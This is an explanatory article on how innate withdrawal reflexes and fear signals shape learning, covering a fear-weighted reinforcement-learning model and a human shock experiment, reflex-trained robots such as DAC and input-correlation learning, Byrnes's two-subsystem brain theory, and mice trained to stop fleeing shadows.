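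They call the underlying problem the *safety-efficiency trade-off*: an agent that explores more boldly finds rewards sooner but suffers more harm on the way. Most learning algorithms add rewards and punishments into a single total, so a large gain later can make up for an early loss, but an animal killed by the early loss never reaches the later gain.

### Two learners and a weight

The model contains two learners. One is an ordinary Q-learner, like OBELIX's, which learns the values $Q(s,a)$ and counts pain as negative reward. The other learns only about pain. It takes the reward signal $R$ and keeps the negative part, as a positive number:

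$$p = -\min(R, 0)$$

A reward of 1 gives $p = 0$, and a painful step with $R = -0.1$ gives $p = 0.1$. From these numbers it learns a fear value $V_p(s)$, the total pain to expect from state $s$ onwards:

$$V_p(s) \leftarrow V_p(s) + \alpha\,\bigl[p + \gamma V_p(s') - V_p(s)\bigr]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily future pain counts. Rewards aren't in this equation, so finding food in a painful place doesn't reduce the agent's fear of it. Only painless visits reduce that fear, and the agent doesn't make them if it avoids the place.

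Some of the actions in each state count as withdrawal, and fear adds to the score of those actions only:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \begin{cases} (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) + \omega V_p(s) & \text{if } a \text{ is a withdrawal} \\ (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The higher an action's score, the more likely the agent is to take it. The weight $\omega$ depends on $\Omega$, a running average of the Q-learner's recent prediction errors. If $\delta$ is the latest error, then

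$$\Omega \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\Omega + \eta\,|\delta|, \qquad \omega = \min(\kappa\Omega,\ 1)$$

The main simulation used $\eta = 0.06$, which sets how quickly the average responds, and $\kappa = 6.5$, which converts the average into a weight. Psychologists call this kind of average *associability*, and earlier studies had linked it to amygdala activity in people learning to fear something. A weight based on associability differs from Dorfman and Gershman's, which depends on whether actions affect rewards.

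Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has learned a value of 0.5 for approaching and 0.1 for withdrawing, and that the fear value of its state is 0.6. At $\omega = 0.2$, approaching scores 0.4 and withdrawing 0.2, so the agent tends to approach. At $\omega = 0.6$, approaching scores 0.2 and withdrawing 0.4, so it tends to withdraw. The two actions tie at $\omega = 0.4$, which corresponds to an average error of about 0.06. If the average error is 0.1, the agent tends to withdraw, but eight steps without surprise would bring the average below the level at which the actions tie. Above an average of about 0.15, $\omega$ reaches its maximum of 1 and the learned values have no effect.

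The average rises with any surprise, including a pleasant one. In the simulated mazes, an unexpected goal worth 1 produced ten times the error of an unexpected pain of 0.1, so it raised the weight of fear ten times as much. This does little harm in a place with no fear value, because there is no fear to amplify. But in a place the agent already fears, an unexpected reward makes it more likely to withdraw for a while.

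### Pain against steps

Mahajan and colleagues first ran the model in a grid of squares. The agent had to get from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner, and some squares on the way were painful. One move in ten went sideways instead of in the chosen direction. Each agent learned over 1,000 episodes, and the team averaged the results of ten runs. They measured safety by total pain and efficiency by the total number of steps.

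Of the three fixed weights the team tried, 0.5 led to the least pain. At 0.1, the agent reached the goal in fewer steps but with more pain. At 0.9, it did badly on both measures, because an episode ended only when the agent reached the goal, and an agent that kept withdrawing wandered for so long that it accumulated pain anyway.

A weight of 0.9 may also have made the agent's other choices more random. It shrinks a learned advantage of one action over another from 0.4 to 0.04. With the settings at the end of training, an agent choosing between two such actions would pick the better one 74% of the time instead of almost always.

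The agent with the flexible weight suffered little more pain than the agent with a fixed weight of 0.5, and it needed far fewer steps. Its weight fell during training, as intended, but settled at 0.42 because some moves always went astray, which kept the average prediction error above zero. At that weight, the agent in the example above would still slightly prefer withdrawing to approaching. An agent in an unpredictable world therefore stays fearful however much it learns, even if the unpredictability is harmless.

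It's not clear how much of the improvement came from letting the weight change. A fixed weight of 0.42 might have done nearly as well, and the team did not include one in this comparison. They had also tuned the flexible agent for each environment, by searching for the values of $\kappa$ and of the averaging speed that gave the best result on

$$\frac{1}{P^2 + S^2}$$

where $P$ and $S$ are an agent's total pain and total steps, each as a fraction of the worst agent's. The fixed weights were three round numbers that nobody had tuned. Mahajan and colleagues say plainly that their claim is a modest one, that some settings ease the trade-off. They also report that the result holds up when they vary the settings, move the reward or use other grids.

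### Hardwired actions that came from training

In an animal, evolution would supply the withdrawal actions. The team produced them by first training an agent in the same grid with only the punishments present, starting it from random squares. The resulting "hardwired" response was therefore a map of which way to move from each square to avoid the pain in that particular grid. A mouse can inherit a tendency to run from looming shapes, but not knowledge of where the thorns are in its own field.

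An *eLife* reviewer of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* pointed out that an agent would have to meet a great deal of danger in this preliminary training, but allowed that the training could represent a long evolutionary process. The pain totals cover only the learning that came afterwards, so they understate how much pain a single agent would undergo to acquire this protection by itself. A more realistic test would give the agent one general rule, such as backing away from whatever just hurt it, and use that rule in grids it had never encountered.

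The agent also starts with no protection, because the running average and the fear values both start at zero. The team chose zero for the average because they had no principled way of choosing another value. Fear therefore has no influence until the agent has been both surprised and hurt, so the agent is least cautious when it knows least, the opposite of what was intended. This matters little when each injury carries a penalty of 0.1, because the weight rises quickly after a few surprises. If the first injury could be fatal, the agent would need a high starting weight and some fear of places it had never visited. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that animals may have something like this, since a dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum makes mice avoid new objects.

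### When fear hides the larger reward

A second simulation used a T-shaped maze with a reward of 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right. To reach the larger reward, the agent had to cross a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5. The team judged the right-hand goal only marginally better after allowing for the delay, and an agent without fear went to each goal about equally often. The higher they set the fixed weight of fear, the less often the agent went right.

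Fear changed what the agent learned as well as what it did. A Q-learner learns the value of a distant reward by reaching it and then passing that value back, one step at a time, to the states that lead there. An agent that rarely crosses the painful patch rarely starts this process, so the states on the right keep low values. Even if the weight of fear later fell, the agent would have little reason to go right.

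Whether this is a failure depends on what the pain represents. If the 0.5 is the only harm from crossing the patch, the agent gives up a slightly better outcome. If it stands for an injury that might not heal, taking the small safe reward is sensible, and a separate memory for pain is useful because it keeps the larger reward from cancelling the pain. Nothing in the model distinguishes the two cases.

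A third maze had three routes to the goal with different amounts of pain. Raising the fixed weight made the agent safer up to about 0.7. Beyond that, pain and steps could both increase, and at 0.9 the agent spent much of its time on the longest route, which had no pain. Mahajan and colleagues suggest this as a model of harmful anxiety. They tested only fixed weights in the T-maze, so those results don't show whether a flexible weight would have let the agent discover the larger reward.

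### Heavier punishment as an alternative

Another *eLife* reviewer argued that an ordinary Q-learner would probably give the same results if each punishment were scaled up, for example from 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison agent without fear used unscaled punishments, so the simulations don't rule this out. Mahajan and colleagues accept the point and no longer argue that a separate fear system is necessary.

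They defend the separate fear value on other grounds. Brain-imaging studies have not reliably located a mechanism that sets sensitivity to punishment, whereas researchers know a good deal about the circuits for learned fear. A separate fear value could be how the brain makes punishments count for more. The two designs also differ in what they learn. Tripling every punishment distorts the Q-values permanently, so the agent would go on overestimating how bad the painful patch is. In the fear model, the learned values still estimate the true balance of reward and pain, and the distortion applies only when the agent chooses. A simulation of both agents in a world that gradually became predictable could show whether this difference matters.

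### Stinging jellyfish

The team looked for a flexible weight in people by putting 28 healthy adults in a virtual sea. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and turned one of four colours, and the person had about two seconds either to reach out and touch it or to pull their hand back. They then received either nothing or a painful electric shock to the hand, set at 80% of the strongest level they were willing to tolerate throughout the experiment.

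| Jellyfish | Trials 1–120 | Trials 121–240 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Touching avoids the shock 80% of the time, withdrawing 20% | The same |
| 2 | Withdrawing avoids the shock 80% of the time, touching 20% | The same |
| 3 | Shock on half the trials, whatever the person does | Like jellyfish 1 |
| 4 | Shock on half the trials, whatever the person does | Like jellyfish 2 |

People received 89 shocks on average. The expected number was 120 if they chose at random and 66 if every choice was right, so people had learned a good deal but not everything.

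The model predicts that fear will have less influence in the second half of the task. In the first half, a person who has learned the odds for jellyfish 3 expects a shock with probability 0.5. If a shock counts as 1 and no shock as 0, their error is 0.5 on every trial. In the second half, someone who touches it expects a shock with probability 0.2, so their error is 0.2 on four trials in five and 0.8 on the other, an average of 0.32. The average error shrinks by about a third, and the weight of fear should shrink with it. People should then pull back wrongly less often, and fear should slow their touches and speed up their withdrawals less than before.

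The direct measures of these effects gave no statistically significant result. Mahajan and colleagues explain that participants who wrongly withdrew might have been afraid or might have been trying out the other option, and that the measures couldn't separate fear from a general preference for touching. They also recorded brain activity, muscle activity and sweating, but movement spoiled the recordings, so they had no physical measure of fear to compare with the choices.

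Support for the flexible weight comes from a comparison of four models fitted to people's choices: simple learning from shocks, the same with a constant preference for one action, a version that added a fixed weight of fear, and one in which the weight followed the average error. The team estimated how well each model would predict data left out of the fitting, so that a model would not score better just because it had more adjustable parts. The flexible version predicted best, but the largest single improvement came from adding the constant preference, which for most people was a preference for touching. The next largest came from replacing the fixed weight with a flexible one.

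The models ranked the same when they also had to predict reaction times. To predict these times, the team used a *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence builds up unevenly until it reaches a limit and triggers a choice. Evidence builds up faster when the gap between the scores for touching and withdrawing is bigger. The best model matched the spread of withdrawal times well but the spread of touching times less well.

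This is reasonable evidence that the bias changed during the experiment, but weaker evidence that uncertainty changed it. The jellyfish became more predictable in the second half for every participant, so people might instead have become less fearful because they got used to the shocks or more practised at the movements. None of the four models had a weight that simply fell with time. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include jellyfish that go from predictable to unpredictable. If uncertainty sets the weight, the bias should then return.

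Uncertainty also differs from lack of control. A jellyfish that stung every time, whatever the person did, would soon produce no prediction errors, so the weight would fall to zero even though the person had no control. The team cite research suggesting that control matters more than predictability, but their experiment changed both together.

The reviewer who proposed heavier punishments also thought the task was too artificial to reveal much about real decisions, since people kept touching stinging jellyfish and some jellyfish stung them for backing away. Some artificiality is hard to avoid, because an experiment can reveal a harmful tendency to withdraw only if withdrawing is sometimes wrong. The reviewer also suggested testing the model on the public data from Sporrer and colleagues' virtual field, but the team left escapes of that kind for future work.

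### A soft limit on pain

Mahajan and Seymour, who both worked on the model, place it among other methods of safe learning in their 2026 review. They divide these methods, as García and Fernández proposed in 2015, into those that change the agent's goal and those that change how it explores.

*Conditional value at risk*, for example, changes the agent's goal to maximising its average result in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose one route gives a reward of 10 on 95% of trips and −100 on the rest, while another always gives 3. The risky route is better on average, at 4.5, but an agent that considers only the worst 5% of trips compares −100 with 3 and takes the safe one. Mahajan and colleagues called this the correct solution to the wrong problem. The fear model instead keeps the ordinary goal and adds a crude push away from danger.

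The review therefore groups the fear model with methods that change exploration. The most similar of these is a 2013 method by Gehring and Precup, which also keeps a running average of prediction errors and gives a bonus to actions whose results the agent can predict. That bonus steers the agent away from anything unpredictable, whether or not it hurts. In the fear model, uncertainty only increases existing fear, so an unpredictable but painless place gives the agent no extra reason to withdraw.

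Mahajan and Seymour also compare the model to a *constrained* learning problem, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit $b$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] \le b$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward and $c_t$ the cost, such as pain, at step $t$. They describe the fear system as enforcing a soft version of this limit. The model contains no $b$, so a large enough expected reward can lead the agent into lethal danger, as the *eLife* reviewer noted. In the earlier example, with $\omega$ at 0.9, the agent would still tend to approach if it expected approaching to be worth more than 5.5. At $\omega = 1$ no reward could lead it into danger, but $\omega$ doesn't stay at 1 once the agent's predictions improve. The model is therefore better suited to pains that add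 up than to injuries that an agent must never suffer.

The review argues that the trade-off between safety and efficiency may be fundamental. It cites work showing that stricter limits slow reward learning in constrained problems, and a proof that more risk-sensitive agents need more experience. These results concern different algorithms and different definitions of safety, so they make a general law plausible but don't establish one.

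Both papers apply the model to anxiety and chronic pain. After an injury heals, someone may keep avoiding movement and so never discover that it no longer hurts. Mahajan and colleagues propose that the weight on the fear signal may stay high after the world becomes predictable again, whereas most theories attribute the avoidance to too much fear. As a treatment, they suggest helping patients learn what they can and can't control. Nobody has yet tested this in patients.

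The model also leaves out the fact that animals in acute danger often feel less pain, which helps them escape. Hunger or thirst can also suppress the pain of an injury. Both effects work against a system that makes an uncertain animal more cautious, and the review lists reconciling them with such a system as an open problem.

### Radio cues for simulated robots

Two 2026 papers by a group of engineers and psychologists in Italy apply related ideas to navigation. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues) and *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues) simulate four robots searching for a radio beacon on a 24 by 36 metre grid. Doorways, which the papers call gates, lead to places with a clear line of sight to the beacon. In other areas the robots lose their GPS signal, and their estimates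 of their own position become much worse.

The robots' Pavlovian response was to approach gates and avoid areas without GPS. Shan and colleagues added it to the learned value of each action:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta\, g(s,a), \qquad g(s,a) = \begin{cases} +|V(s)| & \text{if } a \text{ leads into a gate} \\ -|V(s)| & \text{if } a \text{ leads into an area without GPS} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

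The bonus for gates applied only when a robot came from a place without a line of sight. $V(s)$ is the learned value of the robot's current position, and $\beta$ is the weight of the Pavlovian response. Both papers cite the fear model as an influence, but Shan and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 1, so uncertainty did not change it.

Uncertainty instead settled a different contest, between a Q-learner and a planner that practised on remembered moves. The system counted how often each one's prediction errors were close to zero. With $n$ near-zero errors out of $N$, its reliability was

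$$\chi = \frac{n(N+1)}{N-n}$$

and each received a share of control in proportion to its reliability. For example, a planner with 90 near-zero errors out of 100 would score 909 and a Q-learner with 50 would score 101, so the planner would get 90% of the control. Robots with the Pavlovian response ended up relying less on the planner. Shan and colleagues think this is because the response kept them out of confusing areas, which made the Q-learner's own predictions more reliable.

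Both teams measured how many steps the robots took to find the beacon as training progressed, and compared the full system with versions that lacked the Pavlovian response, the planner or both. Guidi and colleagues ran 60 simulations, and Shan and colleagues averaged 40. In both studies, robots with the Pavlovian response became competent much earlier, and the full system learned fastest. Shan and colleagues' version settled after about 200 episodes. They also tested a signal that penalized wasted steps more heavily as the battery ran down and time passed, which sped up learning further.

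These comparisons show that the response helped this system, but not that it beats other ways of giving a robot the same information. Shan and colleagues assumed that the robots had already learned what gates and areas without GPS meant, and a rival method with the same prior knowledge might have learned as quickly. The evidence for greater safety is weaker than the evidence for speed. It comes mainly from maps of the robots' paths, on which the Pavlovian robots kept further from the areas without GPS. Those areas could make the robots' measurements less accurate, while the penalty for hitting a wall or another robot was part of the ordinary reward.

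The design also has a weakness in that learning sets the strength of the response but the designers fixed its direction. On a Pavlovian account, chicks chasing a retreating food cup have the same weakness. Because the formula ignores the sign of $V(s)$, a robot that had learned to expect heavy losses beside a certain gate would be pulled through it more strongly, even if the gate caused those losses. To avoid the gate, the robot would need learned action values large enough to outweigh the pull.

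Neither paper used a physical robot, but Mahajan and Seymour describe an earlier system by Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe in which separate learners for reward and punishment steered a small wheeled robot through mazes. In those experiments, learning to avoid pain early on helped the robot reach its goals later.

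## Robots whose reflex trains the learner

When a robot bumps into a wall and backs away, whatever it sensed just before the bump could serve as a warning next time. Brooks's Genghis learned in a similar way from a danger signal, belly contact, but that signal never took over its legs. In the robots described here, a collision triggers a fixed withdrawal and also changes what the robot has learned, so that it turns away earlier on its next approach. The designers intended the robot to bypass the reflex in this way, by acting before the trigger.

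### Two reflexes and three layers

Distributed Adaptive Control (DAC) is a robot architecture that Paul Verschure and two colleagues first described in 1992. Verschure, Voegtlin and Douglas used a three-layer version in *Environmentally mediated synergy between perception and behaviour in mobile robots* (2003).

The *reactive layer* contains the reflexes. A collision activates an internal state of aversion, which makes the robot avoid the obstacle. A target activates a state of appetite, which makes the robot approach it. Built-in connections settle any conflict between the two states. When neither is active, the robot explores.

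The *adaptive layer* learns which sights go with collisions and which go with targets. For a single internal state, such as aversion, its equations reduce to

$$y = u + \sum_j w_j c_j, \qquad \Delta w_j = \eta\, y\,(c_j - \gamma\, w_j\, y)$$

Here $u$ is the collision signal, $c_j$ is how strongly the robot senses cue $j$, $w_j$ is the weight of that cue, and $y$ is the resulting level of aversion. The constant $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, and $\gamma$ limits how large the weights can grow. Suppose the robot bumps into a yellow wall for the first time, with $u = 1$, $c = 1$, $w = 0$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$. The weight of yellow rises from 0 to 0.1. After more bumps, seeing yellow produces enough aversion to make the robot turn before it touches the wall. The turn is a Pavlovian response because it is the same movement the robot would make after a bump.

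When the robot reaches a target, the *contextual layer* saves the sequence of sights and actions that led there. Later, it repeats the actions from the saved sequence that best matches what the robot is sensing. This layer switches on only when the adaptive layer has become good at predicting the robot's sensory cues. DAC tests this by comparing a running average of the prediction errors, much like the one in the fear model, with a fixed threshold.

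Even then, the contextual layer controls the robot only while the reactive layer is inactive, so a reflex always overrides a stored plan. In Allen, by contrast, the wandering layer could replace the run-away command.

### A small robot among coloured patches

Verschure and colleagues tested DAC on a small two-wheeled robot called Khepera, in an arena with a yellow wall and coloured patches on the floor. Infrared sensors at the front detected collisions, and the targets were patches of light. After the robot had learned for a while, the team recorded where it went.

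With the contextual layer disabled, the robot had learned to avoid the walls, but it mostly followed them and occasionally veered away, so it reached the lights only by chance. With the layer enabled, it used the patches to return to places where it had found light. The highest estimated probability of going from one particular patch to another was 0.25 without the layer and 0.75 with it.

In simulation, 1,000 robots ran with the contextual layer and 1,000 without it. Learning to avoid collisions raised the number of targets the robots found per collision, and enabling the contextual layer raised it much further. Because the score is a ratio, the second improvement could have come from fewer collisions, more targets, or both.

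The contextual layer also changed what the robots had to learn. A robot that repeats successful routes sees less of its surroundings. The spread of the robots' positions fell from 15.1 to 14.2, on a scale where covering the arena evenly scores 15.4 and taking the shortest circuit of the targets scores 11.2. The robots also saw less varied sights, which were easier to predict, so prediction errors stayed low and kept the contextual layer switched on. The errors crossed the threshold 3.86 times on average, compared with 6.31 in robots without the layer.

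No internal connection runs from the contextual layer back to the adaptive one, so this effect came entirely from the robots' own movements. It probably has a drawback, because a robot that keeps to familiar routes learns little about the rest of the arena and may have only its reflexes to rely on if something forces it off those routes.

### Learning from the rise of the reflex signal

Bernd Porr and Florentin Wörgötter (2006) introduced *input-correlation learning*, a simpler method with a clearer stopping point, in *Strongly improved stability and faster convergence of temporal sequence learning*. They give the example of a hot surface. Its radiated heat reaches the skin before the hand touches it, and the pain of touching it makes the hand withdraw. Young children don't yet react to the early warning and hurt themselves.

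Let $u_0$ be the reflex signal, such as pain or a bump, and $u_1$ the earlier cue. A filter turns each signal into a trace that fades over time, so some of the cue's trace is still there when the reflex signal arrives. The strength of the response is

$$v = \rho_0 u_0 + \rho_1 u_1$$

The designer fixes the reflex weight $\rho_0$. The cue's weight $\rho_1$ starts at zero and changes according to

$$\frac{d\rho_1}{dt} = \mu\, u_1\, \frac{du_0}{dt}$$

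where $\mu$ is the learning rate. The cue gains weight when it is active while the reflex signal is rising, and loses weight when it is active while the reflex signal is falling. A cue that comes before the bump is strongest during the rise, so it gains more than it loses. A cue that comes after the bump misses the rise and only loses weight.

An example robot has a range-finder, a bump sensor and a fixed response of turning away from whatever it hits. The numbers in this example are invented, with $\mu = 1$.

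1. On its first approach to a wall, the robot detects the wall in advance but does nothing, because $\rho_1 = 0$. It hits the wall, and the reflex signal rises from 0 to 1 while the cue's trace is at 0.8. The robot turns away, and the signal falls back to 0 when the trace has faded to 0.3. The weight gains 0.8 and loses 0.3, so it ends at 0.5.
2. On the next approach, the range-finder signal starts a turn before contact, but the turn is too weak and the robot brushes the wall. The reflex signal reaches only 0.4, so the weight gains $0.4 \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 0.2$ and ends at 0.7.
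3. On the third approach, the turn is strong enough and the robot misses the wall. The reflex signal stays at zero, its rate of change is zero, and the weight stays at 0.7.

From then on the robot turns early and learns nothing further, but the reflex is still connected at full strength. If an obstacle is where the range-finder can't detect it, the robot will hit it and turn away as it did at first.

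Porr and Wörgötter (2003), in *Isotropic Sequence Order Learning*, had already tested a forerunner of this rule on a real robot with a prewired retraction reflex. The robot learned to use its range-finders to avoid the collisions that triggered the reflex. The earlier rule multiplied the cue by the rate of change of the whole response $v$ rather than of the reflex signal alone. Since $v$ includes the cue's own contribution, the weights could keep changing after the reflex was no longer triggered. In a later simulation at a high learning rate, a robot first learned to steer towards disks that gave off sound, but its weights then drifted until it steered away from every disk and never touched one again. The 2006 rule removed this drift.

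### How fast the robots learned

In the 2006 simulations, a single contact with a disk was sometimes enough for the robot to learn. A physical robot that had to find white disks on the floor took longer. Its reflex was to turn sharply towards a disk just as it drove over one. The bottom line of its camera image triggered the reflex, and the top line, which showed the floor further ahead, provided the cue. After about ten contacts, the robot began turning towards disks from around 50 cm away, and after about 15, it reached roughly 90% of the disks its camera could see.

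Porr and Wörgötter compare this with a 1995 robot by Sebastian Thrun that learned a similar task by Q-learning and needed about 100 episodes to reach the same success rate. The comparison is rough because the robots and learning rates differed, but it makes sense that Q-learning would take longer, since it has to discover by trial and error which action works. The reflex already supplies the right action, so the robot only has to learn its timing and strength.

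The disk experiment involved approach, but another test came closer to a protective reflex. In it, a controller heated and cooled a container of water to keep it at a set temperature. Pulses from a second heater disturbed the temperature, and the signal that switched this heater on served as the cue. At 70 °C and with a high learning rate, the system learned after one pulse to keep the temperature from overshooting. It took much longer to learn not to cool the water too far afterwards.

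This speed depends on a good reflex. In their proof that the weights settle, Porr and Wörgötter assume a stable, appropriate reflex and a learning rate low enough to prevent an excessive response after the first experience. The learner also can't invent a different kind of response. If the reflex is to back away from a wall when it would be better to slow down and drive alongside it, the robot will learn to back away sooner.

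Later designs gave the learner more freedom. Manoonpong, Wörgötter and Morimoto (2010) used input-correlation learning to get a quick start on balancing a pole, then reinforcement learning to improve. In *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (2018), robots start with built-in reward seeking and collision avoidance, which guide early learning. A reinforcement learner can then inhibit specific reflexes. If a designer lets the learner inhibit collision avoidance, the robot's protection depends on what it has learned. *Distributed Adaptive Control* (2020) proposes DAC for a robotic recycling plant. There, the adaptive layer makes a milder change, adjusting the distance a robot keeps for safety.

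### When the cue stops being reliable

A cue may not appear before a danger. The robot then bumps into something and the reflex responds, so the robot is no worse off than before it learned. Input-correlation learning does not change the weight in this case, because the cue signal $u_1$ is zero.

The opposite failure, avoiding something harmless, is harder to correct. If the range-finder signal comes from a curtain that the robot could push through, the robot still turns away. The reflex signal therefore stays at zero, the weight never changes and the robot keeps avoiding the curtain. The same rule keeps useful lessons from fading, and Porr and Wörgötter present a test that demonstrates this persistence as evidence of stability. They paired a cue with a reflex signal about 50 times, then presented the cue alone many more times, and its weight did not fall.

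An error signal in the opposite direction could correct the false alarm. The disk robot had such a signal because its reflex could turn it either left or right. If it learned to turn too sharply to the left, it met the disk off-centre, and a reflex to the right reduced the weight. A bump sensor can detect that the robot turned too late, but not that it turned unnecessarily.

DAC has the same difficulty in the simplest case. When a cue with some weight appears without a collision, it activates the aversive state by itself. With $u = 0$, $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the change in weight is $\eta w(1 - w^2)$, which is positive for any weight between 0 and 1, so the robot becomes more averse to the harmless cue. Such a weight can fall only if something else, such as a collision, also activates the state.

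A designer could make unused weights decay slowly so that false alarms would fade. But useful warnings would fade too, and the robot would occasionally have to bump into things to relearn them. That might be acceptable for a light robot hitting a padded wall, but not for a person touching a hot stove.

### A brainstem that defers or overrides

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposes that much of the brain learns from its reflexes. In *Two subsystems*, part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2022, revised January 2026), he divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, amygdala and striatum. He argues that it learns from scratch, so its output is useless at first and improves only through experience. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions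 and sends training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

On this view, each part needs its own way of processing the senses. Evolution can connect an escape reflex to a fixed detector for expanding dark shapes in the superior colliculus, but not to the neurons in the visual cortex that represent hawks, because which neurons those are depends on the animal's experience. This fits Evans and colleagues' finding that mice still fled from such shapes when the visual cortex was silent.

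*The short-term predictor*, the next part of the series, gives the example of a golfer who hears someone shout "Fore!" and is hit in the face by a ball half a second later. The blow triggers an innate flinch, which also serves as a training signal. A learning circuit then strengthens the connection between the flinch and whatever was active about 0.3 seconds earlier, in this case the shout. After a few such blows, the golfer flinches at the shout.

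Byrnes points out that the flinch gives the learner more information than a punishment would, because a punishment shows only that something went wrong, while the flinch also shows what the learner should have done. The innate flinch works from birth, and the learned flinch can respond to warnings that no ancestor encountered, such as the low ceiling of a particular cave.

A delay of 0.3 seconds is too short for many useful predictions. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes describes how a switch in the Steering Subsystem could extend it, using the production of digestive enzymes as his example. Let $p$ be the amount of enzyme the predictor calls for and $R$ the amount that the innate circuit sets when it intervenes. The amount the body makes is

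$$x = \begin{cases} R & \text{in override mode} \\ p & \text{in defer-to-predictor mode} \end{cases}$$

and the predictor then moves towards that amount, by $\Delta p = \alpha(x - p)$ in simplified form. While the innate circuit defers and the situation stays the same, $x = p$ and the predictor learns nothing. It learns from the overrides.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and someone starts eating a new food, with $p = 0$. The innate circuit detects food without enough enzyme and overrides the predictor with $R = 1$, so $p$ rises to 0.5. Two more meals bring it to 0.75 and then 0.875. The idea of eating this food is now enough to start enzyme production before the first bite. If the person keeps expecting the food and not getting it, the innate circuit eventually detects that the body has been making enzymes for a long time with nothing to digest. It overrides the predictor with $R = 0$, and $p$ drops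 to about 0.44.

The robot in front of the curtain lacks this second kind of override, which corrects unnecessary responses as well as those that come too late.

### Waiting on a ladder

For digestion, an innate circuit can easily detect a false alarm, because no food arrives. It is harder to see how one could detect that a feared danger isn't real. Byrnes suggests that the circuit may cancel a fear response that has gone on too long, and illustrates this with a story by the psychiatrist David Burns. When Burns was a schoolboy afraid of heights, a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly disappeared and did not return.

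In Byrnes's account, the predictor kept signaling fear because the situation had not changed. The brainstem eventually forced Burns's body back to its resting state, and the mismatch retrained the predictor. Byrnes admits that this feels like "speculation piled on top of speculation", though he thinks it is right. The simplest version of the model predicts a sudden drop in fear like the one Burns described, so a steady fade while the situation stays the same would be evidence against that version.

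On this account, someone who climbs down before the override can happen will stay afraid, like the robot that always turns away from the curtain.

### Evidence and objections

Byrnes offers several reasons to believe in such predictors. They would help an animal prepare for danger, for example by raising its heart rate before a lion appears so that its muscles are ready in time. They match everyday experience, since people salivate before they eat but can't salivate at will the way they can wiggle a thumb. Evolution could have built the system gradually, because even a very simple version would help an animal. Fruit flies have small learning modules that also seem to use dopamine as a training signal.

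His anatomical evidence is more specific. If each predictor serves one innate reaction, the amygdala should contain many small groups of cells with different connections. Byrnes cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues of two such groups, which respond in different circumstances and connect to different downstream cells. He also cites a 2020 paper on dopamine cells that become active when something unpleasant happens, and notes that most of the areas they reach are where he would expect predictors of bodily reactions. These findings are compatible with his theory, but they don't show that an override trains a predictor. Byrnes says he has no "smoking-gun proof" and that he worked through the switching model in his head without simulating it.

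*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk, calls Byrnes's account a "remarkable synthesis". This is informed support, but the writer already held a similar view, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain.

The most disputed part of the theory is the claim that most of the brain learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably reject it because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. One reader of his series cited the example of newborn opossums, which climb into their mother's pouch and latch on to a teat after less than two weeks of gestation. The newborns have had almost no time to learn, and the reader doubted that a brainstem could manage such a complex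 task. Byrnes replied that infant rats still suckle normally after surgeons remove their cortex. But the surgery leaves other parts of his Learning Subsystem in place, so this evidence answers only some of the objection.

The same reader suggested that a predictor might start with a rough innate flinch and improve it through experience. Byrnes would bet against this in people, but points out that it would still require a training signal. Reflexes could therefore train the learner even if it doesn't learn from scratch.

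A more direct test would let an animal flinch when something hits it but block the signal that returns to the predictor, perhaps by silencing the dopamine cells that Byrnes thinks carry it. If he is right, the animal should keep flinching at each blow but never learn to flinch at the warning. If it does learn to, something other than that signal must be training it.

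## Mice that learn not to flee

Mice that run to a shelter when a dark shadow expands overhead may keep fleeing even when the shadow is harmless, because they can't find out that staying put would have been safe. A robot that turns away from a harmless curtain has the same problem, since it never learns that it could have pushed through.

*Overwriting an instinct* (Mederos, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) examines how mice learn to stop running. Mice that could reach a shelter often kept fleeing from a dark shadow over many repetitions and several sessions. So the team used a barrier to keep them from the shelter while harmless shadows appeared overhead, faint at first and then darker. After the barrier was removed, the mice rarely fled. The team also switched off parts of the brain during or after training to find out which ones the learning needs.

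### Training behind a barrier

Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues devised the method in *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* (2022). They put each mouse at one end of a box 50 cm long, behind an opaque wall that hid the shelter. A shadow appeared every 40 seconds, three times at each of eight rising contrast levels, so training took 16 minutes. The team then removed the wall, usually gave the mouse seven minutes to explore, and tested it with three shadows at full contrast.

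Untrained mice fled on 125 of 132 trials. The 59 trained mice fled on only 6 of 177 and never froze instead. The effect lasted, since four mice first tested two weeks after training didn't flee at all.

The trained mice had learned something about the shadow. A loud noise at this end of the box still made them flee on 11 of 12 trials, and they retreated from a live cricket about as often as untrained mice did, so they had not become fearless in general or learned that this end was safe. Eight mice that saw only full-contrast shadows behind the wall learned just as well, so the gradual rise in contrast was unnecessary.

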